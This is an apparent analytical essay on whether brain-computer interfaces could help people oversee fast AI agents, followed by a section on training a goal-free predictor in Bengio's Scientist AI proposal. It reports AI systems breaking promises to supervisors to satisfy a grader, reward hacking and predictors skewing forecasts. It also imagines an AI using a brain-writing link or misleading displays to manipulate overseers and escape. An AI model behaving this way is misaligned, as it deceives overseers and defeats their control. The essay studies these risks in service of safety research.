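According to 江, the Davis patient's implant conveyed more than 180,000 sentences in 3,800 hours, or about 47 an hour. If the sentences averaged ten words, that is 8 words a minute, far below what the implant could handle. The patient presumably spent the rest of the time listening, reading, thinking or not using the device, just as most people are silent much of the time, so a channel ten times as fast would have been idle even more.

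An implant that records more brain activity also picks up more that the user never meant to say. Jiang notes that a speech decoder has to distinguish the words a person is about to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. If an overseer silently reads "approve the transfer" in an agent's request, her implant should not send it as an order. She therefore has to select or confirm what goes out, which takes time no matter how much the implant can record. Jiang expects better BCIs to bring real gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and making fewer errors, but expects later gains to depend increasingly on how quickly people can form and confirm what they mean.

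### Recording from more neurons

Brain implants can already carry more information than people send through them. Paradromics (2026) measured how much information its implant's recordings contained about sounds played to two sheep, and found averages of 202 and 230 bits per second nine to ten months after surgery. Paradromics says this is 10 to 20 times higher than the results in Neuralink's trials. But people in Neuralink's tests have to choose every target, while the sheep only had to hear sounds from a loudspeaker. The sheep results show that the electrodes and wireless link would not be the bottleneck even if a person could express 200 bits per second.

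More electrodes might still help if the present ones miss most of what a person intends. McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a survey on a personal blog, reports that Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 electrodes and that the company's target for 2028 is more than 25,000. Meeting that target would mean doubling the number about every five months. From the 1950s to about 2010, the number of neurons that researchers could record at once doubled about every seven years. Even if 25,000 electrodes each recorded one neuron, they would cover about one in 3.4 million of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

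Covering more neurons doesn't raise the information rate in proportion. Suppose $N$ neurons all carry the same quantity, such as the direction in which someone wants to move a cursor, each with a signal $s$ times as strong as its noise (in terms of power). If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, one reading of all of them conveys at most

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + Ns)$$

With $s = 1$, recording from 1,000 neurons gives 5.0 bits and recording from 25,000 gives 7.3, which is less than 50% more. Real neighbouring neurons share some of their noise, which makes the gain even smaller. The gain could be much larger if the added electrodes reached areas that carry different information, such as the meaning of a sentence as well as the movements of the mouth.

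Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is an example of how loosely performance depends on the number of electrodes. Popular Science reports Musk's claim that Arbaugh doubled the previous world record with only 10% to 15% of his electrodes working, which would be about 100 to 150. Musk did not say which record he meant.

### Surgery, moving electrodes and drifting signals

*Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) describes how surgeons place the implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying the electrodes into the brain tissue. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026 the company said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start its first pivotal trial, the kind of large trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental,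 and the company mentioned only people with ALS as possible participants.

The speech study's design reflects how early the technology is. 凤凰网 reports that its main outcome is the number of problems with the device or the surgery in the first 12 months, with speech performance second. A patient who can't talk may reasonably accept such risks. It is hard to see why a healthy software reviewer would take them to save 45 seconds on a six-minute job.

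Electrodes can move after they are implanted. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that several electrode threads pulled back out of Arbaugh's brain in the weeks after his operation, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. In the second patient, 39% of the electrodes were working, according to Popular Science. Surgeons have since found better ways to fix the threads in place, according to McGill.

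The brain also reacts to the electrodes. It shifts slightly with every heartbeat and turn of the head, which irritates the tissue around stiff electrodes, and scar tissue can form between an electrode and the neurons it is supposed to record. Flexible threads are meant to reduce this. The patient at Davis was still using the implant after 19 months, which is encouraging, but someone who got one at 30 to help at work would want it to last for decades or be easy to replace.

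The signal an electrode picks up changes over time, even if the electrode doesn't move. Some neurons stop firing or drift out of range and others become detectable, so a decoder trained on last week's patterns starts to make mistakes. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week on calibration, which retrains the decoder on the current signal.

Neuralink has reduced the need for calibration with a method borrowed from language models. Łysoń explains that the company had more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, mostly without labels for what the person was trying to do. It trained a neural network to find recurring patterns in the recordings, then trained decoders on the network's output, which changes less from day to day than the raw signal. Some participants now calibrate for about ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its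 last calibration.

A shared model that worked for new patients straight away would be better still, but Neuralink has not built one yet. According to Łysoń, models that combine data from several participants have not improved live control. Academic researchers are trying the same approach. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people.

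Progress has been fastest on drift, and nothing about the brain seems to rule out solving that problem or keeping threads from coming loose. Surgery will probably get safer too, though opening the skull may never be worthwhile for small gains.

### Writing to the brain

A merge would also need writing to the brain, which is far behind reading from it. The best-known attempts try to restore sight. In 2021 a team in Spain described a blind woman who had a grid of 96 electrodes in the visual part of her brain for six months. When the team stimulated several electrodes at once, she saw patterns of spots, which let her identify some letters and the edges of objects.

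That was remarkable for someone who had been blind for years, but it is a very slow way to take in text. An implant that showed one letter every second without mistakes would let its user read 12 words a minute, or about 1 bit per second. A sighted person who reads 240 words a minute takes in about 20 bits per second. Adding electrodes helps only to a limited extent, because spots of light that are close together can merge.

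Even if engineers solved these problems and built a visual implant as sharp as the eye, a healthy person overseeing an AI would gain very little. The implant would be like a second screen, and she already has more on her first screen than she can read. Her senses don't limit how much she takes in, so an implant would help only if it gave her understanding directly, without her having to read.

Nobody knows how to do that. Jiang considers the simpler case of physical skills and explains why even those would be difficult to copy. If a device imposed one pianist's brain activity on another person, the pattern would have to fit that person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. A pianist's skill is spread across this whole system, and practice adjusts it. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether factual knowledge is different.

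Facts may well be easier, since they don't depend on the shape of anyone's hands. But an overseer who understands a program has connected it to other programs she has seen, to bugs she remembers and to her idea of what the users want. These connections differ in every brain. To give her that understanding, a device would have to find where her existing knowledge is stored and change a very large number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, without damaging that knowledge. Present devices make groups of neurons fire, and the brain would still need its usual time to learn from that.

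Writing to the brain is therefore partly an engineering problem, because finer stimulation would help, and partly a problem of basic neuroscience that more electrodes won't solve. When reading from the brain, the brain itself may limit the speed, because people need time to decide what to say. Better devices will test this. If a person with an implant could make genuine choices at 100 bits per second, the ceiling that Zheng and Meister propose would be wrong, and Musk would be right that people's bodies have been slowing them down. The current record for an implant is 13% above the top of the range for an ordinary mouse user.

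## Whether a faster human can control a faster machine

Even if engineers overcome these limits and build an interface that makes people ten times as good at checking an AI's work, the AI will keep improving. According to niplav, if a BCI makes overseers twice as fast or twice as intelligent, the benefit disappears once the AI's own speed or intelligence doubles.

### How long a tenfold gain would last

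Let the AI's capability double every $T$ months, so that after $t$ months it is $2^{t/T}$ times what it was. The interface multiplies human capacity by $k$, once. The gap between the two is back to its original size when $2^{t/T} = k$, which happens after

$$t = T \log_2 k$$

Estimating $T$ requires a measure of capability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to METR's fit as of October 2026. With $k = 10$, $\log_2 k$ is about 3.32, so the gain lasts 429 days, or 14 months. The doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, which gives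 a range of 11 to 17 months. At the older pace of about seven months per doubling, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, the gain would last 23 months.

Because $k$ is inside a logarithm, each further tenfold improvement in the interface adds only another 14 months. The megabit per second that Musk has talked about is roughly 100,000 times the current cursor record. Even if people's ability to check an AI rose in proportion, which it wouldn't, the gain would last less than six years.

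The formula makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that a tenfold gain in human capacity exactly offsets a tenfold rise in the time horizon. But the horizon measures how hard a task is to do, and checking the work may get harder more slowly. If the effort of checking grows only with the square root of the horizon, the gain lasts twice as long, about 28 months. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, the person may not have to keep up at all.

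It also assumes that $T$ stays the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. METR's measurements can't easily test this prediction, because its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours and it has no time horizons for many of the newest models.

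The interface might also keep improving. Cursor BCIs have improved by 13% a year since 2017. If human capacity grew at that rate after the initial tenfold jump, the gain would last 15 months instead of 14.

Fourteen months is longer than the few weeks or months that Carl Shulman expected enhancement to let people keep up, and it could still be valuable if safety researchers did something important in that time. But it is only a delay, and it starts when people get the device, even if they aren't ready to use it.

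### The person as the bottleneck

When an AI is weaker than the person it works with, the AI limits what the two can do together. niplav points out that the person becomes the limit once the AI is better at most of the work. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to write a program and an overseer takes 10 minutes to check it. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes, and the overseer's check takes up two thirds of that time. A BCI that makes her ten times faster too cuts the job to 6 minutes. But when the agent speeds up tenfold again, the job takes 1.5 minutes, and her check again takes up two thirds of it. Without her, the agent would finish in a third of the time, just as it would have before she got the BCI.

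Checking may get harder as well as relatively slower. niplav expects advanced systems to use increasingly alien concepts, which somebody or something has to translate into human ones before an overseer can judge them.

The problem is much worse when people oversee many agents at once. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each writes 100 tokens a second, together they produce

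$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times 60 \times 0.75 = 4.5 \text{ million words a minute}$$

It would take 18,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute, to read all this as it appeared. If an interface made everyone read ten times faster, it would still take 1,800 people. Even a single agent would produce 4,500 words a minute, nearly twice what one of these faster readers could read.

Much of that text matters to an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what she has to follow: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other parts of the system. According to the paper, agents generate all this faster than users can meaningfully review it.

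### Sampling, summaries and trusted AI

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, but doesn't have to review every action. Limits on what AI agents may do without permission can keep most of their work within safe bounds, and automated checks can direct people to the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

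Experienced users already seem to work somewhat like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, and the agents pause to check in more as tasks get more complex. The report concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

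How well random sampling works depends on how often an agent misbehaves. If overseers read a share $f$ of the output and recognise harm whenever they see it, their chance of catching at least one of $n$ harmful actions is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Eighteen people could read a thousandth of what the 1,000 agents write. If the agents repeated a harmful shortcut 500 times, these readers would have a 39% chance of seeing it. A tenfold faster interface would let them read a hundredth and raise that chance to over 99%. This is probably the strongest argument for faster overseers. But for a harmful action that happens only once, the chance would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The readers may also catch it too late, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions.

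Summaries would save far more reading time than a BCI. If a trusted AI condensed the agents' output a thousandfold, the same 18 people could read all the summaries at ordinary speed. But they would know only what the summaries included, so their control would depend on whether the AI was honest and competent. Critics of BCIs would then be right about much of their case, because an AI would do most of the checking, someone would have to align that AI, and the human's speed would matter much less.

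*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) finds a similar dilemma in scientific publishing. When people submit more than reviewers can handle, review happens in name only. An estimated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference in 2026 were entirely AI-generated, and about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Relying on AI to judge submissions brings back the errors that review was supposed to catch, but relying on people uses up the reviewers' time. The paper proposes admitting no more material than people can review. Applied to AI agents, that limit would require 18 readers per agent, which few companies would accept.

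The concession is smaller if the trusted AI is a weaker model that people have tested thoroughly, because it doesn't need to be able to do the work it checks. Scientist AI's guardrail is another attempt to build a checker that people could trust. People would still need to investigate what either checker flagged, and a BCI might help them do that.

People may also get worse at oversight the longer they do it. Users can stop paying attention to the requests they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a related problem an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they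 are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate pauses into the software, rotating reviewers, and giving them practice to maintain their skills. If overseers' skills decline anyway, a tenfold faster interface would improve their oversight less.

### When the human lowers the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people, AI systems and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, where about 0.5 counts as a medium effect. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

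People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

One research group used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one and better on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't and so overrule the AI when it is right.

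Some simple algebra shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Let the AI be right with probability $a$, and suppose the person corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. The person improves the result only if $(1-a)\,r > a\,s$, or

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

She has to be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one when $a = 0.73$, and 99 times as likely when $a = 0.99$. A BCI would help her meet this standard only if it improved her judgment or gave her more time for each case, and sending her verdict faster would do neither.

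The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat it for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI beat people alone ($g = 0.53$), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than either the people or the AI, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that loss to $-0.20$.

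The person and the AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This gives some support to a merge in which a person does the long-term planning and the AI does the rest, at least as long as people are better at planning. The evidence is exploratory, though, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

These studies measure how well people and AI perform tasks, but oversight has a different purpose. A person who makes an agent slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they would stop it from doing something catastrophic. However, in the hotel review study, users couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, even though nobody had designed it to deceive them. It is hard to see why they would do better against an AI that was trying to mislead them.

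### When the AI infers what the user wants

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested a BCI in which an AI "copilot" shares control with the user, and published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the participants as three people without motor impairments and one who was paralysed from the waist down. All four wore an EEG cap, which doesn't require surgery.

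The cap picks up a weak signal, and the decoder had to distinguish only four actions. The paralysed man moved the cursor left, right or up by attempting to move his left leg, right leg or both, and down by staying still, according to an earlier version of the study, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024). In the first task, he had to bring the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. The copilot used the decoded movements to estimate the probability that he was aiming for each target, and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. The researchers had trained it in a simulation, rewarding movement towards the correct target.

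With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets a minute, according to the published abstract, as quoted by Special Education Today. In the earlier version, the other three participants improved by a factor of about 2.3. The person brought the cursor close to the target, and the AI did the precise positioning. The copilot hardly changed how long people took to first reach a target, but it cut the median time they then took to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

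In the second task, a camera located blocks and crosses on a table, and the participants steered a robotic arm over them. The copilot grasped a block whenever the arm came within an inch of it and put it down within an inch of a cross. In a version with one block per attempt, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, according to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). With the copilot, he also moved four blocks to four places in a set order, which he could not do without it. This took him about six and a half minutes.

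The evidence comes from one patient, and the researchers had excluded two other people with spinal cord injuries because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), said that the tasks did not simulate daily life but that the AI helped "without taking control away from the user". Lee and colleagues, however, warn that sharing control in this way may reduce the user's autonomy.

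Fernández is mostly right about this experiment. The researchers had fixed the eight targets in advance and made them equally likely, so the copilot had no basis for favoring one, and the user only had to supply the 3 bits needed to choose among them. He could also see every mistake and often undo it. In some early attempts, the copilot used the direction of movement to guess which block he wanted, and once it picked up the wrong one, which he could put back.

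An overseer of AI agents would be in a much weaker position. No researcher would have listed her possible aims, so the AI would have to think of them itself, and it might leave out the one she had in mind. Like any decoder that guesses from past approvals, it would also tend to miss her rare refusals. She might not notice, because the result would often look like something she could have wanted. University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that one of the study's researchers expects more general AI models to get better at inferring what users intend. That would help patients a great deal, but it would also mean that more of each decision came from the AI.

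A fairer test of whether the user or the copilot decides would give users goals that the copilot rates as unlikely and count how often they achieve them. The AI that interprets a person's wishes should also be separate from the AI she oversees, because otherwise it could settle any disagreement by misinterpreting her.

### What a link that writes could do

A copilot changes what happens after a person has decided, while a device that writes to the brain could change the decision itself. Today's devices can do this only crudely, but a BCI that gave an overseer an instant understanding of a program would have to change what she believes about it. If it could give her a correct understanding, it could also give her a false one, and she would have no obvious way to tell them apart. Whoever ran the device, whether its maker, her employer, a hacker or the AI itself, could influence her judgment.

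niplav argues that limiting the device to a few bits or a small part of the brain might not be enough, because the brain does not consist of neatly separate modules. People have also had a long history of other people trying to manipulate them with words, and have developed some resistance. Nothing comparable has prepared neurons for hostile signals from an electrode. An AI confined to a computer could use such a link to make a person help it escape, for instance by copying it to other machines.

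Governments could misuse the same technology. Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that BCIs could make permanent totalitarian rule much more likely. A state could read brain activity to find people who hide their opposition, and alter it to punish disloyal thoughts as they occur or to produce loyalty directly. Rafferty (2021), the journal version, adds that nuclear weapons could protect such a state from invasion.

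The most worrying part of the argument is that free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships, but dictatorships with BCIs would never become free again. Suppose that in each decade 5% of free countries become dictatorships and 10% of dictatorships become free. In the long run, two thirds of countries are free at any time. If BCIs reduce the 10% to zero, half of the free countries will have become dictatorships after about 135 years and 92% after 500, even though the 5% rate hasn't changed.

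This depends on devices far beyond current ones, and on a state being able to put them on nearly everyone. Rafferty expected the technical barriers to fall quickly, but implants were still experimental in late 2026. Someone would also have to run the system without being subject to it, and a dictator's successor might switch it off. Still, reading from the brain needs much less progress than writing to it, and a state willing to punish loyal people by mistake could use an unreliable detector of disloyalty.

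### Devices that only read

The obvious precaution is to build devices that can read the brain but cannot write to it. niplav accepts that this would prevent a direct takeover, although an AI with access to the recordings might learn about human psychology faster. It might learn, for example, when an overseer is tired and likely to approve things. It could still influence her through her screen. If she inspected its neural network with software that the AI understood, it might arrange the network so that the display misled her, perhaps by suggesting that the AI was suffering.

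Devices that only read from the brain would still allow surveillance. Companies have good reasons to keep recordings from their users' brains, since these help improve their products, and Rafferty notes that governments often demand data from technology companies, even in democracies. He considers promoting good non-invasive devices that mainly read, so that consumers won't want more invasive ones. But he calls this unreliable because such devices might instead show people what is possible and make them want more. Laws could limit what companies record, though governments have often suspended such protections in a crisis.

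The main limitation of a read-only device for oversight is that it speeds up only the information leaving the brain, while a person who supervises agents mostly has to take information in. The device could send her objections faster, report her alarm or warn a colleague that her attention has drifted, but it wouldn't help her read 4,500 words a minute or understand them. Reading ten times faster would probably require a device that writes to the brain.

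## Whether a predictor can be trained without acquiring goals

If people can't keep up with AI agents even with better interfaces, they could use a system that needs less oversight. Bengio and LawZero hope Scientist AI will be such a system, because a Predictor without goals would have no reason to mislead its users. But developers don't write goals into language models either, and some models still behave as if they had acquired goals in training.

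### How goals could get in

A predictor's only actions are its answers. It has a goal, in the sense that matters for control, if those answers depend on the effects they will have. Suppose a hospital asks how likely a ward is to run out of beds this winter, and the evidence supports 30%. A predictor without goals reports 30%, while one with the goal of getting the ward more money might report 60%. Such a goal can also be trivial. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example that a program should have a closing bracket after every opening bracket.

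A language model can acquire goals through imitation. To continue a story about a clerk who hides a mistake from an auditor, it has to predict what such a clerk would write. That prediction is harmless in a story, but it becomes a problem when someone asks the model about its own mistakes and it answers as the clerk would. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues object to the usual way of training language models.

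There is some indirect evidence that models pick up goals in this way. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to copy example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites industry findings that most behaviours relevant to safety are already present after that stage. The small OLMo model that Alparslan and colleagues studied also showed instrumental reasoning before any reinforcement learning. Neither result shows the effect of training on prediction alone, because the example answers can come from other models already trained with reinforcement learning.

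Goals can also come from rewards. For a common method of reinforcement learning, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads. If the behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of a model's attempts, and those attempts score $\bar{A}$ above average, then each batch of training raises the behaviour's weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

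where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour found in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1% with the same advantage. If $\bar{A}$ is zero, the behaviour gains nothing, however common it is. So if steering people never improved a Predictor's score, training would have no direct tendency to spread it.

The remaining possibility is that a predictor acquires goals by accident during training. Many networks can give the same answers to the training questions for different reasons. In one case, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Similarly, a network might predict accurately because accuracy serves some other goal, and its training answers would look the same as an honest network's. Cleaner data and better rewards would not necessarily prevent this.

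### What happens when training rewards effects

The best evidence that training can change what a model aims for comes from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models come to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. The researchers therefore created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend.

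Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more often the first copy breaks the promise compared with the second, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

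The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

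A related experiment on coding style is evidence against the idea that the late version was simply more suggestible. During training, the model gave more weight to preferences attributed to the grader, but it resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, much as before. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and on short Python tasks it identified the right one each time.

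In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alexander Meinke, who worked on the study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if, for example, it sees that it could cheat on a coding test but does the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Adding more tests may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will pass them too. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model has nothing to guide it towards the developers' intentions when no grader is present.

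In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's project for a training course, so it might have missed a small effect. But the result fits with the decline in instrumental reasoning that Alparslan and colleagues found in the same family of models.

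More varied training might explain the difference. Working out what the grader will reward helps in almost any task, while a trick learned in one kind of task often fails in another. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. Multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in the starting probability there. OpenAI may well have trained o3 on a wider range of tasks than Olmo's developers used, but the two models differ in many other ways. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle such questions.

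These studies make it plausible that, as Bengio argues, rewarding a model for its effects can give it a goal its developers did not choose. They do not test whether a model trained without such rewards, as he proposes, stays free of goals.

### Taking the reward away

Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The rule covers the training score, the updates to the network and the choice of which version to keep. It applies to good effects as well as bad ones, so developers may not reward a Predictor because its forecast saved a town from a flood. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and it loses points only if those forecasts differ from the ideal reasoner's.

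The Predictor's training score depends on a fixed set of existing records, so persuading a hospital to cap admissions next month cannot change it. This answers part of the argument by Genewein and colleagues that an oracle trained to reduce its future errors would try to make the world more predictable.

The rule would be easy to break by accident, though. A company might train five Predictors without rewarding any of them for their effects, let customers try them, and keep the one customers liked best. The company would then have selected a Predictor for its effect on people. If customers like flattering forecasts, the company would keep the flattering version, even though nothing in the training code rewards flattery.

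The mathematical version of the rule uses symmetry. In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and a Predictor publishes the probability of a move up. Any probability it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. The Predictor could therefore push the counter towards +10 by publishing 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and all its forecasts would be correct.

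Swapping up and down turns each position into its mirror image. The evidence favours neither direction, so a Predictor without a preference should give mirror-image answers at mirror-image positions. If it publishes 75% at −5, it should publish 25% at +5. The Predictor that steers towards +10 publishes 75% at both, so it breaks the symmetry. A Predictor that steers towards 0 would not break it, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has.

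The ideal reasoner satisfies the symmetry exactly, but a real network's errors will be lopsided. The paper therefore applies the requirement to the training process, which must treat a Predictor that steers up the same as its mirror image that steers down. Such training favours neither direction, but it could still produce a Predictor with a goal by chance.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

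The paper's main theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. The ideal reasoner's beliefs determine this increase. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal reasoner's, and is zero for a perfect match.

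Suppose we sort all possible Predictors into groups with nearly equal loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, counted over networks with random starting values, before any training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. Then

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

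The proof starts within each group, where the share after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the share before, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. This is true of every group, so the bound holds whichever one the trained Predictor ends up in.

If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100 million, the limit is one in ten, and if it is a billion, the theorem guarantees nothing. The rarity of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks is therefore not very reassuring on its own, because the limit depends just as much on how training changes their share.

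Training can make rare things common. Hardly any random network writes grammatical English, but training reliably finds networks that do because grammar lowers the loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ compares Predictors with the same loss, so it counts only increases that better accuracy doesn't explain. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that it should be small because the training score doesn't distinguish a dangerous Predictor from an equally accurate safe one.

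There could still be an indirect connection. To forecast what a chess champion or a fraudster will do, a network must be able to work out good plans. Training might favour compact networks that reuse the same planning machinery for many purposes, including choosing their own answers. If compact networks were more often dangerous than others with the same loss, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large. If nearly every accurate network needed this machinery and tended to misuse it, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be large instead.

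The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

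$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the result is tiny almost entirely because the calculation does assume it. Suppose one Predictor in 100,000 had wrongly learned that people cannot become dependent on a chatbot. It might make nearly all 10,000 errors for that one reason, so the share of dangerous Predictors could be close to one in 100,000. A belief that broad would probably also make its answers about addiction and loneliness less accurate, which would raise its loss, but a narrower mistaken belief would be harder to notice.

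An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. A Predictor's errors can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one direction for each question. In the simplest case, Predictors with the same loss have arrows of the same length that point in random directions. If there are $d$ directions and $m$ of them matter for a particular harm, those $m$ account for an average share $u = m/d$ of the arrow's squared length. For any larger share $v$, the probability that they account for at least $v$ is no more than

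$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right)\right]$$

If 100 of 10,000 directions matter, the average share is 1%, and the probability of a share of 5% or more is at most $e^{-206}$, or about $10^{-90}$. Real Predictors could be asked far more than 10,000 questions, which makes the argument stronger.

However, trained networks may not err in random directions. Bengio and colleagues note that the result can fail if harmful errors add little to the loss. Errors about rare catastrophes could easily add little, since few records concern them. They therefore require training to give questions about harm at least a minimum weight, which should help if the developers have thought of the right harms.

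A simpler result does not require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With unlimited training, the Predictor's answers approach the ideal reasoner's, and using the Predictor becomes as safe as using the ideal reasoner. But every real training run is finite, and we can conclude little from this result about the Predictors that finite training produces.

Even a limit of one in ten might be useful if the Predictor is one safeguard among several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the chance of all ten failing would still be 10%. Training a Predictor differently from the systems it checks might make shared failures less likely. But both would probably learn from much of the same human writing,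 so they could share some mistaken beliefs.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover the Predictor's ordinary mistakes, any agents built around it, or problems that arise only when several Predictors interact. It also does not cover misuse, such as someone using honest answers to plan an attack.

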